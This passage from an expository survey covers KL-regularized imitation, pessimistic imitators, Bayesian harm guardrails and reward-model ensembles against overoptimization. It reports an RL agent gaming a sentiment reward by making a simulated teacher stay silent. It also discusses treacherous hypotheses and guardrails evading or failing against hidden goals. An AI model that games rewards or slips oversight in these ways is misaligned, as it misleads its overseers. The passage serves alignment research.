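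The proof needs only events of the form "step number T has arrived." Such an event first happens at step T, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing T. After a trillion steps, most later step numbers are long strings of arbitrary digits, but some have short descriptions, such as 2⁶⁴, then 2 to the power 2¹⁰, and so on through ever larger numbers.

These numbers may lie far beyond any machine's working life, so the proposition doesn't show that an agent will meet a simple new event soon. For that, Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets. The analogy is reasonable, but how often simple new events occur in practice is an empirical question.

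The theorem also proves only that a policy exists. For a catastrophe to follow, the agent must be able to find the policy, near-maximal utility must be dangerous, and the policy's divergence from the imitator must be within the allowance. The paper doesn't estimate Δ for a realistic case. If Δ were 29 bits, an allowance of about 20 nats would be enough.

### A teacher who learns to say nothing

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that only predicts text and was close to the state of the art at the time. In their test, an agent writes the teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, a separate model scores how positive the reply is, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score. The conversation ends at 256 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process.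 Mixtral also serves as the imitator that the agent must stay close to.

The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for divergence on each token, but could not find a workable setting. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a network that can't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation and sets how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. During the first half of six million training steps, they gradually raised the budget from zero to its final level.

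They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is defensible, since the question is what well-optimized agents do, but it leaves only three agents at each budget.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line is empty, the student's reply tends to be empty too, and the sentiment model rates it as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation, and their rewards add up. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of the nats for these changes in the first few replies. After that, Mixtral itself gave continued silence a high probability, much as the imitator does in the example of the teacher who ignores messages. With 10 nats, the agent's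 budget was too small to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used almost all of it to make some replies empty.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budgets, which halved the allowance per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although one might expect a smaller allowance per token to make the agents behave more like the base model. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation, because the average per token can be low even when behavior has changed permanently.

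They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first agent named, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

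More room to optimize thus produced a worse and simpler teacher. The researchers argue that the imitator was at fault. It seems implausible that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If such conversations are rarer than that, the agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. This is an informed guess, because the researchers could not measure the agent's divergence from real conversations.

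The experiment supports part of the theory, because Mixtral gave a simple, unhelpful pattern enough probability for an agent to exploit it while staying close to the base model. Cohen and colleagues say they did not confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they maximize reward. Silence is simple anyway, and it happened to earn high reward here. They also say that the base model and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full, and that the outcome was bad but not catastrophic. The experiment used a single base model and did not vary how novel the situation was, so it doesn't test the claim that more data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the mechanism helps explain overoptimization in RLHF.

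### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average with a minimum, a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). Their imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps a *top set*. A hypothesis belongs if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it. If the members disagree, these minimums sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act.

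For example, let three hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let α be 0.2. The second qualifies because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, and the third fails because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. Suppose the first hypothesis gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.3. If either hypothesis gives an action zero probability, that action can happen only if the person chooses it.

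The method is safe as long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set, because the imitator then never gives an action more probability than the person does. So KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person) for every policy π, and a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. An agent with a finite budget will therefore never do something the person would never do. The twins in Theorem 1 can't raise the imitator's probability for an action above what the true hypothesis assigns.

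The truth usually stays in the top set. If the data come from the true hypothesis, the expected value of one divided by its posterior weight never increases, so this quantity is unlikely to grow very large, just as a gambler in a fair game is unlikely to multiply a stake by a hundred. The chance that the truth's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is therefore at most δ. With a prior weight of 1/1000 and α = 1/100,000, δ is 1/100, so the truth stays in the top set forever with probability at least 99%.

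Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit the requests for help. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, A is the number of actions and w is the truth's prior weight, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so requests become rarer, though they may never stop. For instance, if θ_t were 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and would keep making them. The bound is also extremely loose. With two actions, w = 1/1000 and α = 1/100,000, its right side is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

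A further theorem covers events that the person would make unlikely but not impossible, and its guarantee is much weaker than the one for things the person never does. The probability of such an event under the imitator tends to zero as its probability under the person does, but the bound falls very slowly. With the same numbers, the bound is below one for a single step only if the event's probability under the person is less than about one in 10 to the power 1.6 million. For merely rare events, such as one-in-a-billion accidents, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing in practice.

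In a small simulation, the method did far better than its bounds. The imitator stood in for a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in roughly 4% of the 12,300 or so steps that called for a recommendation, and no client left. The proved limit for this problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

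Conditions in the simulation were favorable because the true habits were among the hypotheses and a computer could track every hypothesis. For language models, Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator, so they could not repeat the Mixtral experiment with it. A handful of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. Designers must also choose α without knowing the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If α is too high, the guarantee fails, and if it is too low, the agent may hardly ever act on its own.

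### How many requests would a real imitator make?

The number of requests was the main subject of a debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post that presented the method. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a hard case. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses about a person, one of them true, and N decisions to make, any of which could be catastrophic. At one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the false hypotheses support the same catastrophic act. At each of the others, a single false hypothesis flags the correct act as dangerous and the rest support it.

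When one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, the learner can't tell whether that hypothesis is the true one, so it has to make a request at all N decisions. The number of requests grows in proportion to one divided by the truth's prior weight, whereas an ordinary Bayesian forecaster's total loss grows only with the logarithm of that inverse weight. Christiano thought the prior weight of a detailed model of a human being could be below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which would make the number of requests absurdly large.

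Michael Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad but considered it unrealistic. Most false hypotheses about a person are wrong about ordinary behavior, so early observations would eliminate huge numbers of them at once. The remaining hypotheses would be the true one and "treacherous" ones, which predict the person perfectly until a well-chosen moment. On this view, the number of requests depends mainly on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the true one's weight.

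Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm with this property for two actions and a person who never acts at random. The learner acts only if the hypotheses predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or if all surviving hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks the person. Here ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of dangerous hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has prior weight at least δ, the number of requests is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, this is roughly 10,000 requests instead of a million. Christiano accepted the result for that simple case but thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

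Cohen and Christiano disagree mainly about whether treachery makes a program longer. Every twin in Theorem 1 is longer than the hypothesis it was built from. Cohen expects treacherous hypotheses in general to be longer than honest ones, because they must compute what the person would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, because a short program can work out a long one and then run it. If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. Neither had a proof, and how practical the method is depends heavily on the answer.

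A different problem, raised by Evan Hubinger, is that deep learning adjusts one network step by step and doesn't keep a ranked list of rival hypotheses. Training several networks from different starting points may not help much, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. They could all agree on a dangerous act, and taking the minimum wouldn't reveal their shared error.

### Bounding harm directly

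An agent can't go far beyond what people do if it must act as a person might. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar mathematics to the less restrictive question of how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. A *guardrail* estimates this probability and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

The posterior average is a risky estimate of the probability of harm. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 1% and predicts that harm is certain, while all the others predict none, the average probability is only 1%. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote fails when that member is in the minority, so it is safer to listen to the most alarmed member whose view is still plausible.

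They make this precise in three ways. In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Once the true hypothesis has the highest weight, the chosen hypothesis can't predict less harm than the true one, because its product would then be smaller. The theorem guarantees that this eventually happens, but doesn't bound how long it takes.

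If the data can depend on earlier actions, the limit on how far the truth's weight can fall gives a second bound. Write wᵢ for the posterior weight of hypothesis i, hᵢ for its probability of harm and w₀ for the truth's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true probability of harm ≤ maxᵢ wᵢhᵢ / (δ w₀).

For w₀ = 1/1000 and δ = 1%, the maximum must be below one in ten million to certify that the risk is under 1%. The third bound is often tighter. It is the highest harm probability in the same kind of top set that the pessimistic imitator uses, and it holds with the same probability if α is below δ w₀.

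Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes when a payout exceeds a threshold. The agent plays for up to 25 rounds without knowing which of 1,024 reward patterns the machine follows. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the top-set guardrail with a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the plain posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives a guarantee only for α below 1/1,024, at the cautious end of this range. No tested setting therefore combined a useful guarantee with clearly better performance.

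Two later papers develop the idea into a larger design called Scientist AI, a system that predicts but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it to check every action of a more capable agent and block those above a harm threshold. The paper leaves open whether this could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether the predictor itself could be dangerous. They would train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world and to treat most text as evidence that someone made a claim rather than as fact. Training must never reward a prediction for its consequences. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it raises the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared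 with staying silent. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. Their two main assumptions are that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and that training doesn't favor them.

This guarantee is relative to the posterior, and the paper excludes harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. The 2024 bounds were meant to cover the true risk by using the highest risk estimate among the plausible hypotheses. The 2026 guardrail uses the posterior's overall estimate, so it can still miss a real danger that only a low-weight hypothesis predicts.

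Listening to every alarm also causes a problem, which gets worse as the hypothesis space grows. Suppose one hypothesis says that an action does harm whenever people wouldn't understand it. If people have understood every action so far, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the truth does. The construction from Theorem 1 produces any number of such false alarms by adding "after event E, everything is harmful" to the true hypothesis. If the addition takes 30 bits, the variant keeps about a billionth of the truth's weight. But if the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe, α has to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to keep it in the top set. Once the data have singled out the truth and its variants, a top set that wide will include the false alarm, along with nearly every other alarm that is simpler than the truth, so the guardrail would block almost everything new.

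A wide hypothesis space also has advantages. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one about when harm occurs and one about when someone records it. The hypotheses agree until the recording fails, so a guardrail that keeps both could stop an agent before it first tampers with the records. Narrowing the space to remove false alarms might also remove this correct alarm.

The pessimistic imitator handles false alarms better than a guardrail that only blocks actions. Each false alarm prompts the imitator to ask a person for help, and the person's response is evidence against the hypothesis that caused the alarm. The guardrail never learns whether the action it blocked was safe. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior.

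## The mathematics of combining reward models

Developers who train a language model against an ensemble of reward models also have to choose between the average and the worst-case score. Each reward model scores a response, and a rule combines the scores into one number that the language model is trained to maximize. Some rules in use can rank one response above another that every reward model scores higher.

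### Four rules, four responses

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried the mean, the minimum and a penalty on the variance of the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried subtracting the standard deviation. For n scores r₁, …, r_n with mean μ, let σ² be the average of (rᵢ − μ)². The table applies the rules to two responses scored by two members and two responses scored by five:

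| Rule | A: (1, 1) | B: (2, 8) | C: (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) | D: (−0.5, five times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 1 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Minimum, min rᵢ | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Variance penalty, μ − λσ², with λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, μ − σ | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |

Both members score B above A, and all five score C above D. The mean and the minimum always preserve such unanimous judgments. If every member scores y above x, then y has the higher mean. The member that gives y its lowest score gives x an even lower one, so y also has the higher minimum.

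The variance penalty reverses both judgments and gives B a score of 0.5, although neither ensemble member scores B below 2. λ = 0.5 is a realistic setting, since it worked best for Coste and colleagues when they picked the best of many responses. The standard-deviation penalty ranks A and B correctly but reverses C and D.

Raising one member's score rᵢ by a small amount ε changes the combined score μ − λσ² by (ε/n)(1 − 2λ(rᵢ − μ)). This change is negative when rᵢ is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one point at λ = 0.5. B's score of 8 is three points above the mean, so lowering it slightly would raise B's combined score.

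For the general standard-deviation penalty μ − κσ, the corresponding threshold is σ/κ above the mean. None of n scores can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above their mean, so the penalty is safe, meaning that it never reverses a unanimous judgment, if κ is at most 1/√(n − 1). With five members, κ = ½ is safe but κ = 1 is not. No setting makes the variance penalty safe for all scores, but with five members and λ = 0.5, it is safe if all the scores lie within a range of 1.25 points.

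This problem has long been familiar in finance, because investors use the same formula to trade average return against risk. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) notes that the criterion "does not always prefer more to less" and describes a repair. Before applying the formula, one may discard any part of the gains that would lower the score. For B, this means cutting the 8 to 4, which gives a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and a score of 2.5, so B now beats A. But (2, 4), (2, 8) and (2, 100) all score 2.5, and *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) identifies this indifference as the repair's remaining flaw.

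### What the minimum assumes about the scores

Taking the minimum compares scores across ensemble members, so the scores must be on a common scale. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so training doesn't determine the constant.

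Suppose one ensemble member scores responses X and Y at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. If we add 10 to both of the second member's scores, the minimum for each response comes from the first member, so X wins. If we add 10 to the first member's scores instead, Y wins. X has the higher mean in both cases, because adding a constant to one member's scores raises both means equally. To address the minimum's sensitivity to these constants, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

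Reward models can also agree on a ranking that every annotator rejects. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) considers a single reward model fitted to the pooled preferences of many annotators. If every response can have its own score, Bradley–Terry training preserves any preference that all the annotators share. But if the score must be a linear function of a response's features, the fitted model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. Taking the mean or minimum of several such models' scores does not correct an error they all share.

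### A winner that no member ranks first

The response with the highest mean score may not be any member's favorite. In the earlier example, one reward function gave scores of 10, 0 and 6 and another gave 0, 10 and 6, so the third response wins under the mean, and by a larger margin under the minimum. This can be harmless, for instance when one member favors short answers, the other favors detailed ones, and a medium-length answer is a sensible compromise. Whenever one response has a higher mean than another, at least one member agrees with that ranking, even if no member agrees with all of the mean's rankings, whereas no member agrees when the variance penalty puts A above B.

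More seriously, the mean isn't conservative, as Coste and colleagues note, because one member that badly overrates a response can decide the result. Response C has a mean of 1 and so beats a response that all five members score 0.5, although four of the five score the other response higher. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. But it also lets a single low score decide the result, so a response with scores of (−1, 5, 5, 5, 5) loses to one with five zeros.

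### A rule between the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious rule that avoids these reversals. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the members with low scores but must pay for doing so. Let p be the original distribution of scores, with equal weight on each member, and let Q be the adversary's choice. The response's combined score is

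min_Q { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) },

where β is the price per nat of divergence. To find the minimum, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let Q\* be the distribution p(r) exp(−r/β)/Z, which favors low scores. Solving for r gives r = −β log(Q\*(r)/p(r)) − β log Z. Substituting this into the expression above turns it into

−β log Z + β KL(Q‖Q\*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is Q\*. The result is the *entropic rule*:

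score = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

For response B at β = 1, this is −log[(e⁻² + e⁻⁸)/2], or about 2.69. Response A still gets 1, because its scores don't vary. Raising any member's score lowers the average inside the logarithm, which raises the result. So if every member scores one response above another, the entropic rule does too, at every β.

The rule can also be expanded in powers of 1/β:

score = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

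where κ₃ measures how lopsided the scores are. Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The approximation is good when β is large and fails badly when it is small, as B's scores show:

| β | Entropic rule | First two terms only |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5 (the mean) | 5 |
| 10 | 4.56 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 2.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | −40 |
| Approaching 0 | 2 (the minimum) | No limit |

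The entropic rule always gives a value between the minimum and the mean of the scores. It approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary moves less weight, and the minimum as β approaches zero, because the adversary can then put all the weight on the lowest score.

If a response's possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the later terms vanish and the variance penalty is exact. If the rewards of two responses are jointly normal, the penalty also can't reverse a unanimous judgment between them. The difference between the rewards is then normal too, and it can always be positive only if it is constant. In that case both responses have the same variance, and so the same penalty. The reversals come from applying a formula for normal distributions to a few scores that aren't normally distributed.

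Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, with λ set to 1/(2β). They regard the members as a sample from a wider distribution of plausible rewards, and a small sample is likely to miss the worst cases. For example, if that distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correct score at β = 0.2 is −2.5. But the lowest of five draws averages only −1.16, and the entropic rule applied to the draws can't give a score below the lowest one. On this view, a combined score below every member's score can be reasonable. This doesn't justify ranking A above B when both members prefer B. Also, a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%.

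The caution in all these formulas comes from the imagined adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule from a Bayesian account of RLHF, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which has the opposite sign. Under this rule, disagreement raises a response's score, and B gets about 7.31 at β = 1. Uncertainty about rewards therefore doesn't by itself favor a pessimistic rule. The case for pessimism is that training selects for responses whose scores are too high.

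### The same rules applied to policies

The choice of rule also determines how the members' preferred policies combine. RLHF typically maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a base model. (Hahami and colleagues also use β as the adversary's penalty weight, though they say the two weights need not be equal.) The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Averaging the members' rewards therefore gives the geometric mean of their best policies, rescaled to sum to one. Taking the minimum reward instead multiplies each member's best policy by a constant specific to that member, takes the lowest result for each response, and rescales.

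*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence to combine policies without training reward models. The method splits the preference data into separate parts, trains one policy on each, and samples each response in proportion to the lowest probability any policy gives it. If two policies choose among three responses with probabilities (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), and no further adjustment applies, the minimums are (0, 0, 0.4). After rescaling, the combined policy always gives the third response, which each policy alone would choose only 40% of the time. The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues also takes minimums, but instead of rescaling them, it would ask a person for help in the remaining 60% of cases.

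For finite sets of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. Standard methods need data that cover all possible policies. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree, because no response then has a high probability under all of them.

### What averaging removes

All these rules rely on differences between members, so they can't correct an error that every member makes. If every member overrates a response by two points, its mean, minimum, entropic score and both penalized scores are all two points too high. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a recommendation system that uses a standard-deviation penalty, states that bias shared by all members "remains uncorrected".

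Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging helps when errors partly overlap. Suppose each of n members gives a response its true quality plus an error with variance σₑ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the ensemble's mean error is then

v = σₑ² (1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n).

Independent errors would give σₑ²/n, so the ensemble is worth only

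n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members, its *effective size*. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of 5/3, or about 1.7. Even infinitely many members would be worth only two.

The remaining error matters more when a developer searches for high scores. In *best-of-K* sampling, a model writes K responses and the ensemble picks the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors average zero and that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. If e is the ensemble's mean error on a response, the average of exp(te) is then at most exp(t²v/2) for any t. The largest of K errors satisfies

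E[max error] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2,

and choosing the best t gives √(2v log K). This limits how much the ensemble overrates the response it picks, on average. The picked response's true quality falls short of the best available by at most twice as much.

With σₑ = 1 and five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6. The limit on overrating is about 2.0 points for 32 responses, 2.9 for a thousand and 4.1 for a million. With independent errors, the limit for a thousand responses would be 1.7. The limits can be loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the shortfall in quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

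Such a model also can't produce overoptimization in the strict sense, where expected quality falls as the score rises. If quality and error are independent and both normal, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so more search keeps raising expected quality, though by less than it raises the score. Expected quality can fall only if these assumptions fail, for example if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. These bounds do not cover that case.

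### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is an unreliable sign that a response is overrated. Write each member's error as e_j = c + u_j, where c is shared and the u_j are independent of it and of each other. The variance of the mean error is Var(c) + Var(u)/n, while the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is Var(u)(n − 1)/n. The disagreement doesn't depend on c, so the members can agree closely and all be wrong. They can also disagree widely while their errors cancel in the mean.

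Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this problem. For any function h of the responses that averages zero, every member gives every response the same score whether the true quality is q and the members' errors are e_j, or the quality is q + h and the errors are e_j − h. If h is higher for longer answers, for instance, longer answers might really be better, or all the members might overrate them. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

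Outside evidence is also hard to get. If researchers measure quality with another reward model, that model's errors show up in every ensemble member's measured error and look like an error the members share. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because their errors cancel when researchers compare the two sets of results. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as outside measures, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to disagree about which answers were better.

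Afrin and Shihab also audited ensembles of real reward models. Four models from three families had an effective size of only about 1.5. Using these ensembles instead of a single model to pick the best of 32 responses reduced the overestimate of the chosen response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 points for one response generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The quality shortfall shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The audit measured quality with another reward model, whose own errors would make the members' errors look more alike, so the true effective size may be higher.

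In a separate audit on math problems with checkable answers, no combination rule clearly picked better answers than the plain mean. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use these data to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores, and they estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Larger ensembles converge, but perhaps to the wrong policy

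Suppose an ensemble consists of n reward models drawn independently from some distribution, for instance by separate training runs, and all rewards are bounded. Let r̄ be the average reward model in that distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as n grows, the true reward of the policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches that of the policy trained on r̄, with a gap of order 1/√n. This limit is the best possible result for the given KL penalty if r̄ equals the true reward, but if r̄ is biased, it is the result of optimizing a biased reward.

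The proof combines two facts. The ensemble's mean differs from r̄ by an amount of order 1/√n, and policies trained on similar rewards earn similar true rewards. The second fact depends on a constant that can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. For B = 5 and β = 1, this is about 22,000. If the true reward and the members' errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the worst-case bound would require about 49 billion members to guarantee a gap below 0.1. The theorem therefore explains why ensembles help, but developers can't use it to decide how many members to train.

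Convergence can even lower the true reward. Suppose a base model gives a short and a long answer equally often, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. Half of all reward models score both answers correctly, and the other half score the short answer 1 and the long answer 4. With β = 0.5, a policy trained on a correct model gives the short answer 88% of the time, and one trained on a faulty model almost never does. Training on a randomly chosen model therefore gives an average true reward of 0.44. The mean of a very large ensemble scores the short answer 1 and the long answer 2, and training on it gives an average true reward of only 0.12.

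The minimum would do better here, because it scores the answers correctly if even one member of the ensemble is correct. If every member instead gave the long answer a score of 2, the mean would lead to the same bad policy and the minimum could not help. The theorem covers both cases because it depends only on the average bias, but only the second is strictly a shared error.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe one way a reward model can remain biased even after perfect training. Suppose annotators compare answers that use web search only with each other, and answers from memory only with each other. The data then contain no information about which kind is better, so a reward model can fit every comparison and still rank all the answers of one kind far too high. If ensemble members trained on the same data all favor the same kind, their agreement reflects the missing comparisons between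 the two kinds.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum for the combined reward, which real training may not do. Afrin and Shihab's bounds assume that the reward models' errors average zero and are free of extremes on whatever responses the search produces. The bounds also cover searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet this condition after each reaction. Training can break this condition by moving the policy toward responses on which the reward models are unreliable.

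## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models helps less when its members share more errors. To measure how much it helps, researchers train reward models, optimize a policy against them and check whether the policy's responses really improve. The check is the hard part because there can be far too many responses for people to judge. In one experiment, Coste and colleagues sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

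The usual substitute is a design that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced in 2023. A large reward model, the *gold model*, stands in for people and labels pairs of responses. Researchers train smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels, optimize a policy against the proxies by best-of-K sampling or with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, and score the policy's responses with the gold model. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is overoptimized.

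The researchers measure the amount of optimization by the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-K sampling, this divergence is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is about 3.2 nats for K = 64 and 8.4 nats for K = 12,500.

The design makes true quality easy to measure, but the gold model is itself a network trained on human judgments. If it overrates the same flaw as the proxies do, the flaw is measured as quality.

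### Five members and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion and proxies with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble had the same training data and settings, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time, the researchers ran the experiments once with the gold model's labels intact and once with 25% of them flipped.

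In best-of-K sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average for single proxies, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages are hard to compare with results from other experiments. The shape of the curves is more informative. With clean labels, none of the three combination rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, only the mean did.

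Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. The benefit persisted when the proxies were almost as large as the policy. A fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

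### Human preferences and hacks that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion later the same year. They used human preference data for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR data set) and answering as a helpful assistant. In a third task, they rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article.

They also varied pretraining. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretraining ensemble* contains five models from different pretraining runs, and a *fine-tuning ensemble* contains five from the same run.

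The 25 models performed almost equally well on familiar data. The largest ones predicted human preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more under optimization. When two models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not. Reward models also overrated summaries picked by other models from the same pretraining run. Moving from one sample to the best of 64 raised the picking model's own score by about 2.2 points. The score rose by about 2.0 points under models from the same pretraining run and by about 1.7 under models from other runs.

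The next table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, for the largest reward models and the mean rule. A bigger reward model trained on the same data judged the comparisons.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

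The choice of rule mattered much less than the choice of members. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

With PPO, the policy can move much further from its starting point, and the differences are larger. The following scores are for assistants trained on the smallest reward models with the mean rule. From left to right, the KL penalty gets weaker:

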